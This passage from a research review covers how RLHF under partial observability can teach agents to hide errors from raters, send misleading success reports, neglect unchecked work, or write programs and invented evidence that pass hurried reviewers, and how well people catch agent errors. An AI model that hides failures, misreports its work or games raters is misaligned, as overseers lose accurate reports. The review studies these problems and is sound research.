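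Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the agent's policy exactly and updates on the evidence perfectly. In the illustration, a rater who knows that the agent always hides errors reads every blank log as a failure, so p = 1 and the rater correctly values the policy at 2. A rater who knows that the agent always skips the step has p = 0 and is also correct. But no single value of p is right for both agents, and training turns one kind of agent into another, so beliefs that were accurate can become wrong.

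Suppose that early in training the agent skips 90% of installations and attempts the other 10% with errors hidden. Then 95% of episodes produce a blank log, but only 5% of episodes contain a hidden failure, so the accurate value of p is about 0.05. At that value, hiding errors looks worth about 4.8, which is more than honest logging. The ratings therefore push the agent towards hiding failures, even though the rater is right about how it currently behaves.

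### When suspicion backfires

Being more suspicious also has a drawback. Suppose the installation now succeeds only one time in ten. An honest attempt is worth −0.8, so the agent should skip the step. But skipping leaves a blank log, which a rater with p = 0.5 values at −3. Because the honest attempt looks better to the rater, training produces overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, since a visible failure at least shows that it isn't hiding one.

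A more trusting rater doesn't help. Below p = 1/3, hiding errors looks best to the rater, because it produces a blank log no more often than skipping does and sometimes produces a success. Lang and colleagues likewise find in their version that when success is possible but too unlikely to be worth trying for, standard RLHF never selects the best policy, however suspicious the rater is.

Their second example concerns logs that are too long. An agent has installed the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so a quiet success looks the same as not trying. A "verbose" setting prints a long report, which the rater would rather not read. In the simulated version, a success is worth 5, or 4 with the long report, and a visible failure is worth −1. With even odds of success, installing quietly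 is worth 2 on average, installing with the report 1.5 and skipping 0.

What the agent learns depends on how the rater interprets silence. If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, a quiet installation looks worth −0.25 and a verbose one 1.5, so the agent learns to print long reports. If the rater puts the chance at 90%, skipping the installation looks worth 4.5, because the agent gets most of the credit for a success without risking a failure, so it learns not to install NumPy. Installing quietly is the best policy, but it never looks best, whatever probability the rater assigns, because skipping always produces silence and a quiet installation does so only when it works.

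In the trusting case, the agent meets both definitions. The rater overestimates it, which is deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because its true value is lower and it never produces a quiet success for the rater to undervalue. The formal definition of overjustification is broader than the name suggests, since an agent can meet it by doing nothing, without writing any extra documentation.

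A rater could try to correct for these problems by answering strategically, but Lang and colleagues give a small example in which no way of answering works. One action reliably gives a decent result. Another usually gives a better result but sometimes fails visibly, and it is worth the risk. The rater can't tell the decent result from the better one, so has to rate them the same. If the rater prefers them to the failure, training favours the first action, which avoids the failure more reliably. If the rater marks them below the failure, training favours the failure. A reviewer could be in this position when a careful fix and a superficial one both make the tests pass.

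Agents can also learn to hide problems they didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, some episodes start in a bad state. An agent trained on partial views gives up reward to take a route that makes these episodes look like ones that started well. If an episode does start well, the agent may give up reward to prove it. A coding agent trained this way could have reason to work around an inherited fault without mentioning it.

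### When the learner knows what the rater believes

The learner described so far treats raters as if they saw everything. If it is instead given an exact model of what raters see and believe, it can attribute each rating to what the rater thought had happened rather than to what did happen. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true return function in some situations but not in others.

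It fails in the installation example because the rater sees the same success message whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, their answers depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. The true values are both 10, but −10 for a success with honest logging and 30 for one with errors hidden would give the same average. The rater would answer every possible comparison the same way under either pair of values, so collecting more comparisons would not help. A learner that settled on the second pair would value honest logging at −6 and hiding errors at 12, and would train the agent to hide errors.

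Lang and colleagues call the set of such indistinguishable changes the *ambiguity*, and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. The set ker B contains every change to the return function that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every trace. The set im Γ contains every return function that can arise from adding up rewards for individual states. If only the zero change belongs to both sets, the ratings determine the return function up to a constant.

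The second condition rules out a lot. In the NumPy example, the learner can find separate values for a quiet success and skipping, even though the rater confuses the two. The states involved in skipping also appear in episodes that the rater can identify with certainty, such as visible failures. The learner can work out the value of skipping from those episodes, then use the average value of the two confused cases to solve for the value of a quiet success. In another example, two hidden states look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time, and the delay before the next informative observation is enough to separate their values. Both arguments assume that the rater's values are a sum of rewards for states. If someone judges a long coding episode as a whole, in a way that no such sum captures, the ambiguity may be larger.

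Lang and colleagues tested the idea by simulating raters in four versions of the two installation tasks. They trained a standard learner and one that knew the rater's beliefs on all 28 pairs of distinct trajectories. They repeated each run ten times and got the same result each time. CUDA in the table is software for computing on graphics cards.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's reading of a missing message | Standard learner | Learner that knows the rater's beliefs | Best policy |
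|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs with honest logging |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs with honest logging | Skips | Skips |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with a long report | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of the four cases, and the standard learner found it in none. The success in the second CUDA case is weak support for the method, because both CUDA cases contain the ambiguity described above and the ratings did not guarantee the right answer. Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The method works reliably only in the NumPy cases, where the theory predicts that it should.

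Knowing the rater's beliefs can even make things worse. In one of the paper's examples, two poor options look alike to the rater and a third, better option looks different. The two poor options have the same true value, so the rater's estimate of them is correct and a standard learner picks the third option. For a learner that allows for the rater's uncertainty, more return functions fit the ratings equally well, and some of them rank one of the poor options first. The learner needs a further principle, such as caution, to choose between these functions, and the theory doesn't supply one.

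Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But the bound on that second error grows as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous, so it guarantees little in tasks where two outcomes look almost the same to raters.

### Beliefs about features

The least realistic assumption about raters seems to be that they hold a probability for every possible trajectory. Someone reviewing 400 steps of a coding agent's work doesn't do this, and no developer could write such a belief down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features, which are broad properties such as whether the code is correct or whether the agent changed anything outside its task. The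 true return is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by the extent to which the feature is present. The rater's judgement uses the same values but weights each by the rater's belief about that extent.

This covers mistaken judgments as well as missing information, since a rater can see an entire mathematical proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. It also drops the requirement that the return be a sum of rewards for states.

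Ambiguity also arises when raters always believe that two features occur together, because their ratings then reveal the combined value of the pair but not the value of either one. This ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary enough across all the traces to separate every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré also show that the learner doesn't need the rater's actual list of features. It can use a different model that leaves no ambiguity of its own and can represent every return function, with the matching pattern of feedback, that the rater's true model allows. They suggest building such a model from a large AI system's internal representations, but their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this.

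### Noise and mood

The main theorem requires each trajectory to produce the same trace every time. This is reasonable for a saved log, but a reviewer with twenty minutes may read different parts of it on different days. The learner then receives preference rates averaged over everything reviewers might have noticed, and working backwards from those averages no longer gives exactly G_obs.

Random noise is not necessarily harmful, though, if the errors average out in a known way. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a rater sees one of two signals, which is correct two-thirds of the time, and allows for the errors. If the true values are −1 and 2, the rater expects 0 after one signal and 1 after the other, and a learner that knows the error rate can use those two numbers to recover the true values. The CUDA example is worse because the same message appears every time.

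Lang and colleagues also assume that the rater has no memory or mood, so the same trace always leads to the same belief. The crash video in Dandekar and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In the illustration, a rater who has just discovered one hidden failure might move from p = 0.2 to p = 0.5 and start rating honest logging above hiding. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF*, develop a theory for raters whose hidden internal state affects their feedback. It is hard to apply because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, preference datasets typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice. They sometimes identify the rater, but rarely record the rater's state or what they had seen before.

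The agent in Lang and colleagues' model also sees the complete state of the world, which real agents don't. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the system can't see things like the user's goals and mood and must estimate them with an imperfect model. In real use, the rater and the agent probably each lack information that the other has.

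### When the agent can write to the rater

Lang and colleagues leave out messages from the agent about its own work. In their model, what the rater sees depends on the state of the world, and the agent can influence what the rater sees only by changing that state. They leave for later the problem of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. Leaving out such messages is a large omission for coding agents, which usually finish by telling the user what they did.

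*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) models an assistant whose actions directly affect what a person sees. It proves that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities when the assistant withholds information, so they become less certain but not systematically wrong. If the assistant keeps learning, the person needs to know only its starting policy and the rule by which it changes, but a contractor who rates agent traces knows neither.

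More surprisingly, they find that an assistant that fully shares the person's goals may still have reason to withhold information. If people make more mistakes when shown everything, leaving out some details can improve their decisions. The assistant can also withhold information to learn what the person wants, by watching what they choose when they know less. That second reason disappears if the person can state their preferences directly. So a missing line in a log doesn't prove that the agent has bad goals, and requiring agents to show raters everything could make some ratings worse.

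Messages can also mislead a rater who reasons perfectly. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) treats the text a trained model produces as *Bayesian persuasion*, a framework from economics in which a sender chooses a rule for how its messages depend on the facts, and a receiver who knows the rule draws the correct conclusions. In an invented example, 30% of installations succeed, and the rater approves whenever success is at least as likely as failure. The agent reports success after every success and after three in seven failures. Half of its reports of success are then true. The rater knows this and approves them all, so the agent wins approval for 60% of installations although only 30% succeed.

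The agent gains here only because the rater answers yes or no. If the same rater scored each report by its probability of being true, the average score would be 30% however the agent wrote its reports. This fits Lang and colleagues' result that J_obs equals J for a perfect reasoner who knows the policy. Graded scores therefore give some protection against persuasion, but only if the rater knows fairly accurately how often the agent's reports are false. *The Compliance Gap* shows that no scoring method can recover facts about the agent's behaviour that leave no trace in its text.

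### Work that nobody checks

An agent can also do badly on things that raters don't see without making anything look better. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a result from the economics of employment, in which workers move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. The paper divides the quality of an agent's work into dimensions, only some of which are evaluated. If the agent has limited effort and responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the developer wants, it puts too little effort into the dimensions that nobody evaluates. In the invoice example, the agent might fail to check what the nightly job was for, because no rating had depended on that check.

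Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each tool can go wrong and so can each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions to check and 20 tools give at least 210. Unless evaluation effort grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions covered falls towards zero. The argument is weakest where it assumes that each dimension needs its own check with some minimum effort. One realistic test of the finished invoice page could catch faults in dozens of interactions at once. The argument works better for faults that this test would miss, such as one that appears only after a billing correction.

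When a fault appears only later, the overestimation error depends on when the episode ends. *RLHS* (2025) studies the later consequences of a conversation for the user, and contrasts this with Lang and colleagues' setting, which it describes as limited to the interaction itself. But Lang and colleagues' mathematics allows any finite number of steps, so a developer could include next month's billing run in the trajectory. If the invoice episode ends on the afternoon of the review, the agent's change has a true return of 3, the reviewer sees a return of 3, and there is no overestimation. If it ends after the billing correction, the true return is −7, the patient reviewer still expects 2.5, and the overestimation error is 9.5.

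## How well do people find errors in a long agent record?

Real reviewers miss errors even in the part of a record they can see. Lang and colleagues' theory leaves this out, because it assumes the rater goes wrong only when part of the episode is hidden. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues observed such misses in three small user studies, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace contains the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and, at the end, a final answer.

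### Errors that people missed

In the first study, people thought aloud while running three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan or take over its browser. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. The agent also usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

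The other two tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers. The participant whose pizza order went wrong had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have caught this error by looking at the browser, but not by reading the log more carefully.

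People also disagreed about what counted as an error. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and called that good enough. Three participants noticed that the aquarium charges different prices on different days. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest, and the third the weekend price.

In the second study, participants judged finished work. They saw a question, the agent's answer and a summary of how the agent reached it, alongside the full trace. They said whether the answer was correct, or that they had too little information to tell. The researchers compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

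| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

People were worst at judging wrong answers with the flowchart, the summary that put most emphasis on the agent's process. But the first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each summary had its own set of tasks, with only two wrong answers per set. Harder-to-spot errors in the flowchart's two wrong answers could explain the whole difference. With every summary, people judged right answers more accurately than wrong ones.

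### A display that raised confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots, and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new interface and four with a close version of the original. Half of the answers were wrong. People could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

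The researchers reported the results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of individual scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the ratio. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the ratio is −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65.

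That figure covers only the errors that people caught. Across all tasks, the saving was about 12 seconds (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18), which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch any more errors. The gain came from right answers, of which people rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one.

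The interface made people more confident in their judgements when they missed an error. Their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 (g = 0.85). The researchers suggest that the interface's green check marks may be partly responsible. They had built the interface by hand, and it marked a requirement as met if the agent's trace contained a false statement that it was.

With samples this small, the effects could be much larger or smaller than the estimates. The 95% interval for the effect on time spent on caught errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface might have slowed people down. The interval for the effect on people's confidence when they missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent, but the same 12 people made them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The studies give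 stronger evidence that experienced users often miss errors than they do about which display is best.

### What people went by

In the second study, half of the participants explained at least one mistaken approval by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical". Checking the process did help people catch some errors, because they noticed when the agent had skipped a step they would have taken. But an agent can follow a good plan and still carry out a step badly, for example by copying the wrong number from the right page.

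Other participants were reassured by the mere presence of evidence. One who approved a wrong answer said they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. When several screenshots supported one claim, people often didn't open all of them. In the third study, ten of the twelve participants checked the arithmetic or other parts that were easy to verify, and sometimes missed an error elsewhere.

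In the first study, several people looked mainly at the final result, or read the trace only if something in the result seemed unlikely. That saves a lot of time when errors make the result look odd. But an estimated ticket price looks like any other ticket price, so it gives people no reason to read the trace.

The reviewer in the invoice example could have used all three cues and still approved the change. Adding a cache is a reasonable way to speed up a page, the passing tests are evidence, and the finished page loads quickly. Switching off an old job would look like ordinary cleanup.

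Hiding the agent's process creates difficulties for reviewers. Participants found the specification hard to follow because it left out the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other summaries. They also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it never opened. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

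### Why trained annotators agree more often

People who label agent trajectories for research datasets seem to do much better, at least judging by how often they agree. Nine graduate students judged whether agents had completed phone-app tasks in 931 trajectories for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), graduate students checked long desktop tasks against lists of requirements, and a second annotator repeated 30% of the work for three of the agents. Two people checked 216 trajectories for *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) against safety criteria written for each case. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators independently judged each of 1,128 trajectories on phones, desktops and the web.

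Percentages of agreement can mislead, because two people who fail almost everything will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each annotator assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Hu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 98.6% of the trajectories from one weak agent, OpenCUA-72B, with a kappa of 0.86, which means chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement.

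| Dataset | Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Phone task completed | 88.4% | about 0.77* |
| Hu and colleagues | Desktop task fully completed, three agents | 89.2%, 97.7%, 98.6% | 0.77, 0.88, 0.86 |
| Chen and colleagues | Agent acted safely | 97.2% | – |
| Sun and colleagues | Computer task completed | 83.3% | about 0.66* |

*Calculated from raw agreement and the dataset's final share of successes.

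Sun and colleagues report a higher figure, 0.797, for a "calibrated" version of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. The standard formula gives at most about 0.67 for yes-or-no verdicts with this much disagreement, so the calibration must account for the rest.

The Microsoft participants would probably have agreed with each other less. In the third study, people rejected 54% of wrong answers and accepted 96% of right ones. If two people had those error rates and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 71% of answers, with a kappa of about 0.3. Agreement in the datasets was much higher, and several differences in the work probably contribute to the gap.

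Annotators had clearer standards. Hu and colleagues broke each task into pass-or-fail requirements, and Chen and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each case. Sun and colleagues screened out ambiguous instructions before any agent ran, keeping about 800 of 1,500. They also failed any answer the agent had not obtained or verified in the environment, even if it was correct. An annotator applying that rule to the aquarium task would have to look for the source of every ticket price.

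The results were also often easier to see. When Wang, Gu and colleagues gave four AI models only the last screenshot of a phone task, the models matched the human verdict 81% to 86% of the time. Showing them up to 48 screenshots added only two to seven percentage points, so the final screen was usually enough to judge these tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately favoured questions that nobody could settle from a single screenshot.

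Sun and colleagues' annotators also had more time and preparation. Annotation and later reviews took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 minutes per trajectory. Three people read each trajectory, so each reading took at most 14 minutes on average, compared with just under four minutes in the third Microsoft study. The annotators had also used the software beforehand and had to write down their reasons. *OSWorld-Pro*'s annotators, who spent hours labelling every step of a task, agreed even more closely. None of these studies varied standards, visibility, time and training separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

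### Agreement is not accuracy

Two annotators can agree because they are both right or because the same thing misled them. Two people who trusted the pizza log, for example, would have agreed that the cart held three items. High agreement implies high accuracy only if annotators' mistakes are mostly independent, and with a trace they often won't be, since everyone reads the same agent's account.

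Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 carefully annotated trajectories as candidates for a harder test set and corrected 18 wrong verdicts, or about 5%. The error rate in the whole dataset is probably lower, because they chose this sample for its difficulty, mostly from trajectories on which annotators had disagreed. They describe the failures in the harder set as runs whose records look like completed tasks, and say these runs "briefly fooled even trained annotators".

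Sun and colleagues found that the best AI judges they tested agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.71, within the range of the human figures, but tended to misjudge the same hard trajectories. A majority vote of three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. The most common mistake, about two-thirds of the total, was accepting an incomplete task as a success.

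These judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots they saw changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness. People may weigh text and images differently, and several of the Microsoft participants said they preferred visual evidence. But a human rater who reads the closing summary and skips the screenshots could make the same mistake.

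### Where the error starts

It is easier to tell that a run failed than to find where it went wrong. Hu and colleagues had annotators trace 619 failed desktop runs back to the earliest mistake that was never corrected and without which the task could still have succeeded. In four-fifths of the runs, the mistake was in perception, planning or deciding when to stop, and the screen still looked plausible afterwards. The mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the final step. In one run, the agent had to create five events in a shared web calendar but opened the computer's local calendar by mistake and created them there. Every click worked and the events appeared on the screen, but nobody received an invitation.

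The record often contains a warning before the failure becomes visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), an earlier message or observation contradicted the mistaken belief or action. Agents acted on the contradiction in only seven of these. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

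A human reviewer could in principle have caught many of these failures from the trace. It is harder to tell how easily, because Wang, Wen and colleagues looked only at failed runs. Successful runs may also contain observations that seem to contradict what the agent believes, such as an outdated web page. If such contradictions are common, a reviewer who stopped at every one would waste a lot of time and might reject good work.

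For 88 of the runs, people had already labelled the decisive step, defined as the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared it with the origin, the earliest step at which things went wrong in a way that led to the failure. The origin came before the decisive step in 37 runs (by a median of three steps), was the same step in 40, and came after it in 11. When the origin was earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the mistaken assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. In most of the 11 runs where the origin was later, people had picked a real error that the agents later repaired.

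This comparison suggests that people often blame the step where an error takes effect instead of the one where it starts. However, Claude, an AI model, identified the origins, and the researchers report checking only the 11 later ones by hand. The two definitions also differ, so an earlier origin doesn't make the human label wrong. Correcting either step might have saved the run.

A simple text search found a clearer problem with labels that assign blame. In 25 of the 58 runs from one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those runs. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but the label alone doesn't show where the final answer came from.

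When a developer uses such labels for training, marking down the step where the agent made up a price teaches it more than marking down the step where that price enters the final calculation. A single rating of the whole episode avoids having to choose between the two steps, but it doesn't show which step to change.

### Longer records

Errors should be harder to find in longer records, and the clearest measurements of this come from AI judges. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods found the critical error in 35% to 50% of short trajectories but in fewer than 15% of long ones. The paper's own method still found it in over 20% of the longest trajectories. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compares the longest quarter of trajectories in each dataset with the rest of its results. Accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the long trajectories, while accuracy at judging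 individual steps was only 4 to 13 points lower.

Part of that decline comes from chance rather than attention or memory, because someone guessing which step contains the error will be right 10% of the time with 10 steps and only 1% of the time with 100. Chance also affects the comparison of human and AI labels by Wang, Wen and colleagues. The decisive step and the origin were within one step of each other in 66% of runs from a system that typically took 9 steps, and in 45% of runs from one that typically took 33. Two labels placed at random would also be close together more often in the shorter runs.

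A yes-or-no verdict on the whole task doesn't get harder in this way, but the effect of length on its accuracy is hard to isolate. Sun and colleagues found that failed runs were much longer than successful ones. A lenient judge makes most of its mistakes on failures, so it will look worse on long runs even if length doesn't affect how well it reads them. A rater could also learn to treat length as a sign of failure, which would improve average accuracy but penalize agents that take longer because they work carefully. A fair test would compare short and long records with the same share of failures and the same kinds of error.

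It is also hard to tell whether people give the last steps too much weight. Several Microsoft participants concentrated on the final result, and raters in Knox and colleagues' delivery game gave the end state nearly twice as much weight as the starting position. But the final state is often the best evidence of whether a task succeeded, so attention to it need not be a bias. Attention to vivid steps, such as an error message in red, need not be a bias either, because those steps may stand out because they matter. An experimenter could separate bias from good judgement by placing the same error early in some records and late in others, or by making it more or less conspicuous, while keeping the final result the same. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the display but not the position of the error, and the annotation projects varied neither.

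## Does training on hurried approval make wrong work more convincing?

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies accepted many of an agent's wrong answers, even though the agent had not trained on their verdicts. Training on such verdicts could lead people to accept even more wrong answers, because an error that raters miss earns as much reward as correct work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. Raters accepted wrong outputs much more often after the model was trained, but other researchers have since found faults in the training code that may explain much of the result.

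### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model answered reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it solved programming problems that had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

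For the questions about passages, the researchers used two reward models. The "task-specific" model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the "general" model on users' comparisons of chatbot answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

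Raters then judged the results under time limits. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had already dismissed applicants who did badly or carelessly in a practice round. They sampled 250 questions for each task, paid raters more for correct verdicts, and did not tell them whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

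| Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase in this rate therefore can't come from the model failing on different problems.

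With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Their approval rate rose by 6.0 percentage points and their error rate by 15.6. If correctness stayed constant, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted rose by 10.8 points, and the share that were right but rejected rose by 4.8 points, so greater leniency doesn't explain all of the added errors.

Raters didn't put in less effort, either. They used the full three minutes on questions before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the model's training, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters can't account for the result.

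### How the wrong programs passed

Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test that a rater wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a rater's tests. One passed four of the rater's tests, and the rater was completely certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for handling easy inputs, and raters given ten minutes also tried easy inputs. The programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the lines raters looked for first, such as ones that crash at the end of a list.

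Training made the model's arguments on the questions more consistent. Before, it sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other. It also became better at inventing evidence, and one rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the original training signal caused the larger rise, but doesn't show that the signal resembled what developers normally use.

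### Faults in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment but ended up disputing it. With the general reward model, they reproduced the original pattern of reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

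The causes were in the code. It gave the reward models the question, the two options and the model's argument but not the passage, so they couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. It gave the model in training only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. This estimate is probably close, since GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full passages. On examples without enough information, the model in training could do little except guess an answer and argue well for it.

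Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't take such long inputs. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward rose with it. The reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, disappeared. Their training curve starts at 36%, below chance for a choice between two options, probably because some early responses ran out of space before giving an answer.

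In a further run, the critics put both faults back but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking was still absent. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but changing the model or instructions was enough to stop accuracy from falling. That doesn't fit the critics' summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Their definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall, is also stricter than the original claim needs. A model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays flat would still mislead people more often.

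The new instructions also describe a system that checks each quotation against the passage and marks it as verified or unverified. The repaired experiment is more realistic in some ways, but this system would help the evaluator detect invented evidence, and the original reward models had nothing like it.

Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and ran no human study, so nobody knows how often hurried raters would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, though it had the same blind spot. In the programming setting, they found that the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't rerun the training. In a forum version of the critique (2025), they say they would be "somewhat surprised"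 if these limits explained most of the programming result.

### The original authors' reply

In the forum version, the original authors respond that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They wanted to simulate flawed supervision, since people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. They never prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still describe the effect on human raters as unintended. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

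The point about limited time is reasonable, but a rater with three minutes and a passage can look up a quotation, and the reward model could not because it had no passage. Chandna and colleagues add that the earlier studies cited as precedent gave judges other help, such as verified quotations or an opposing debater. The original paper also described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline without mentioning the missing passages. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the trained model's inputs, so readers could not tell that the two differed.

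### What survives the dispute

The measurements of human error still hold despite the critique. People who had the passage in front of them accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. It is still unclear how often ordinary training would produce a model like this.

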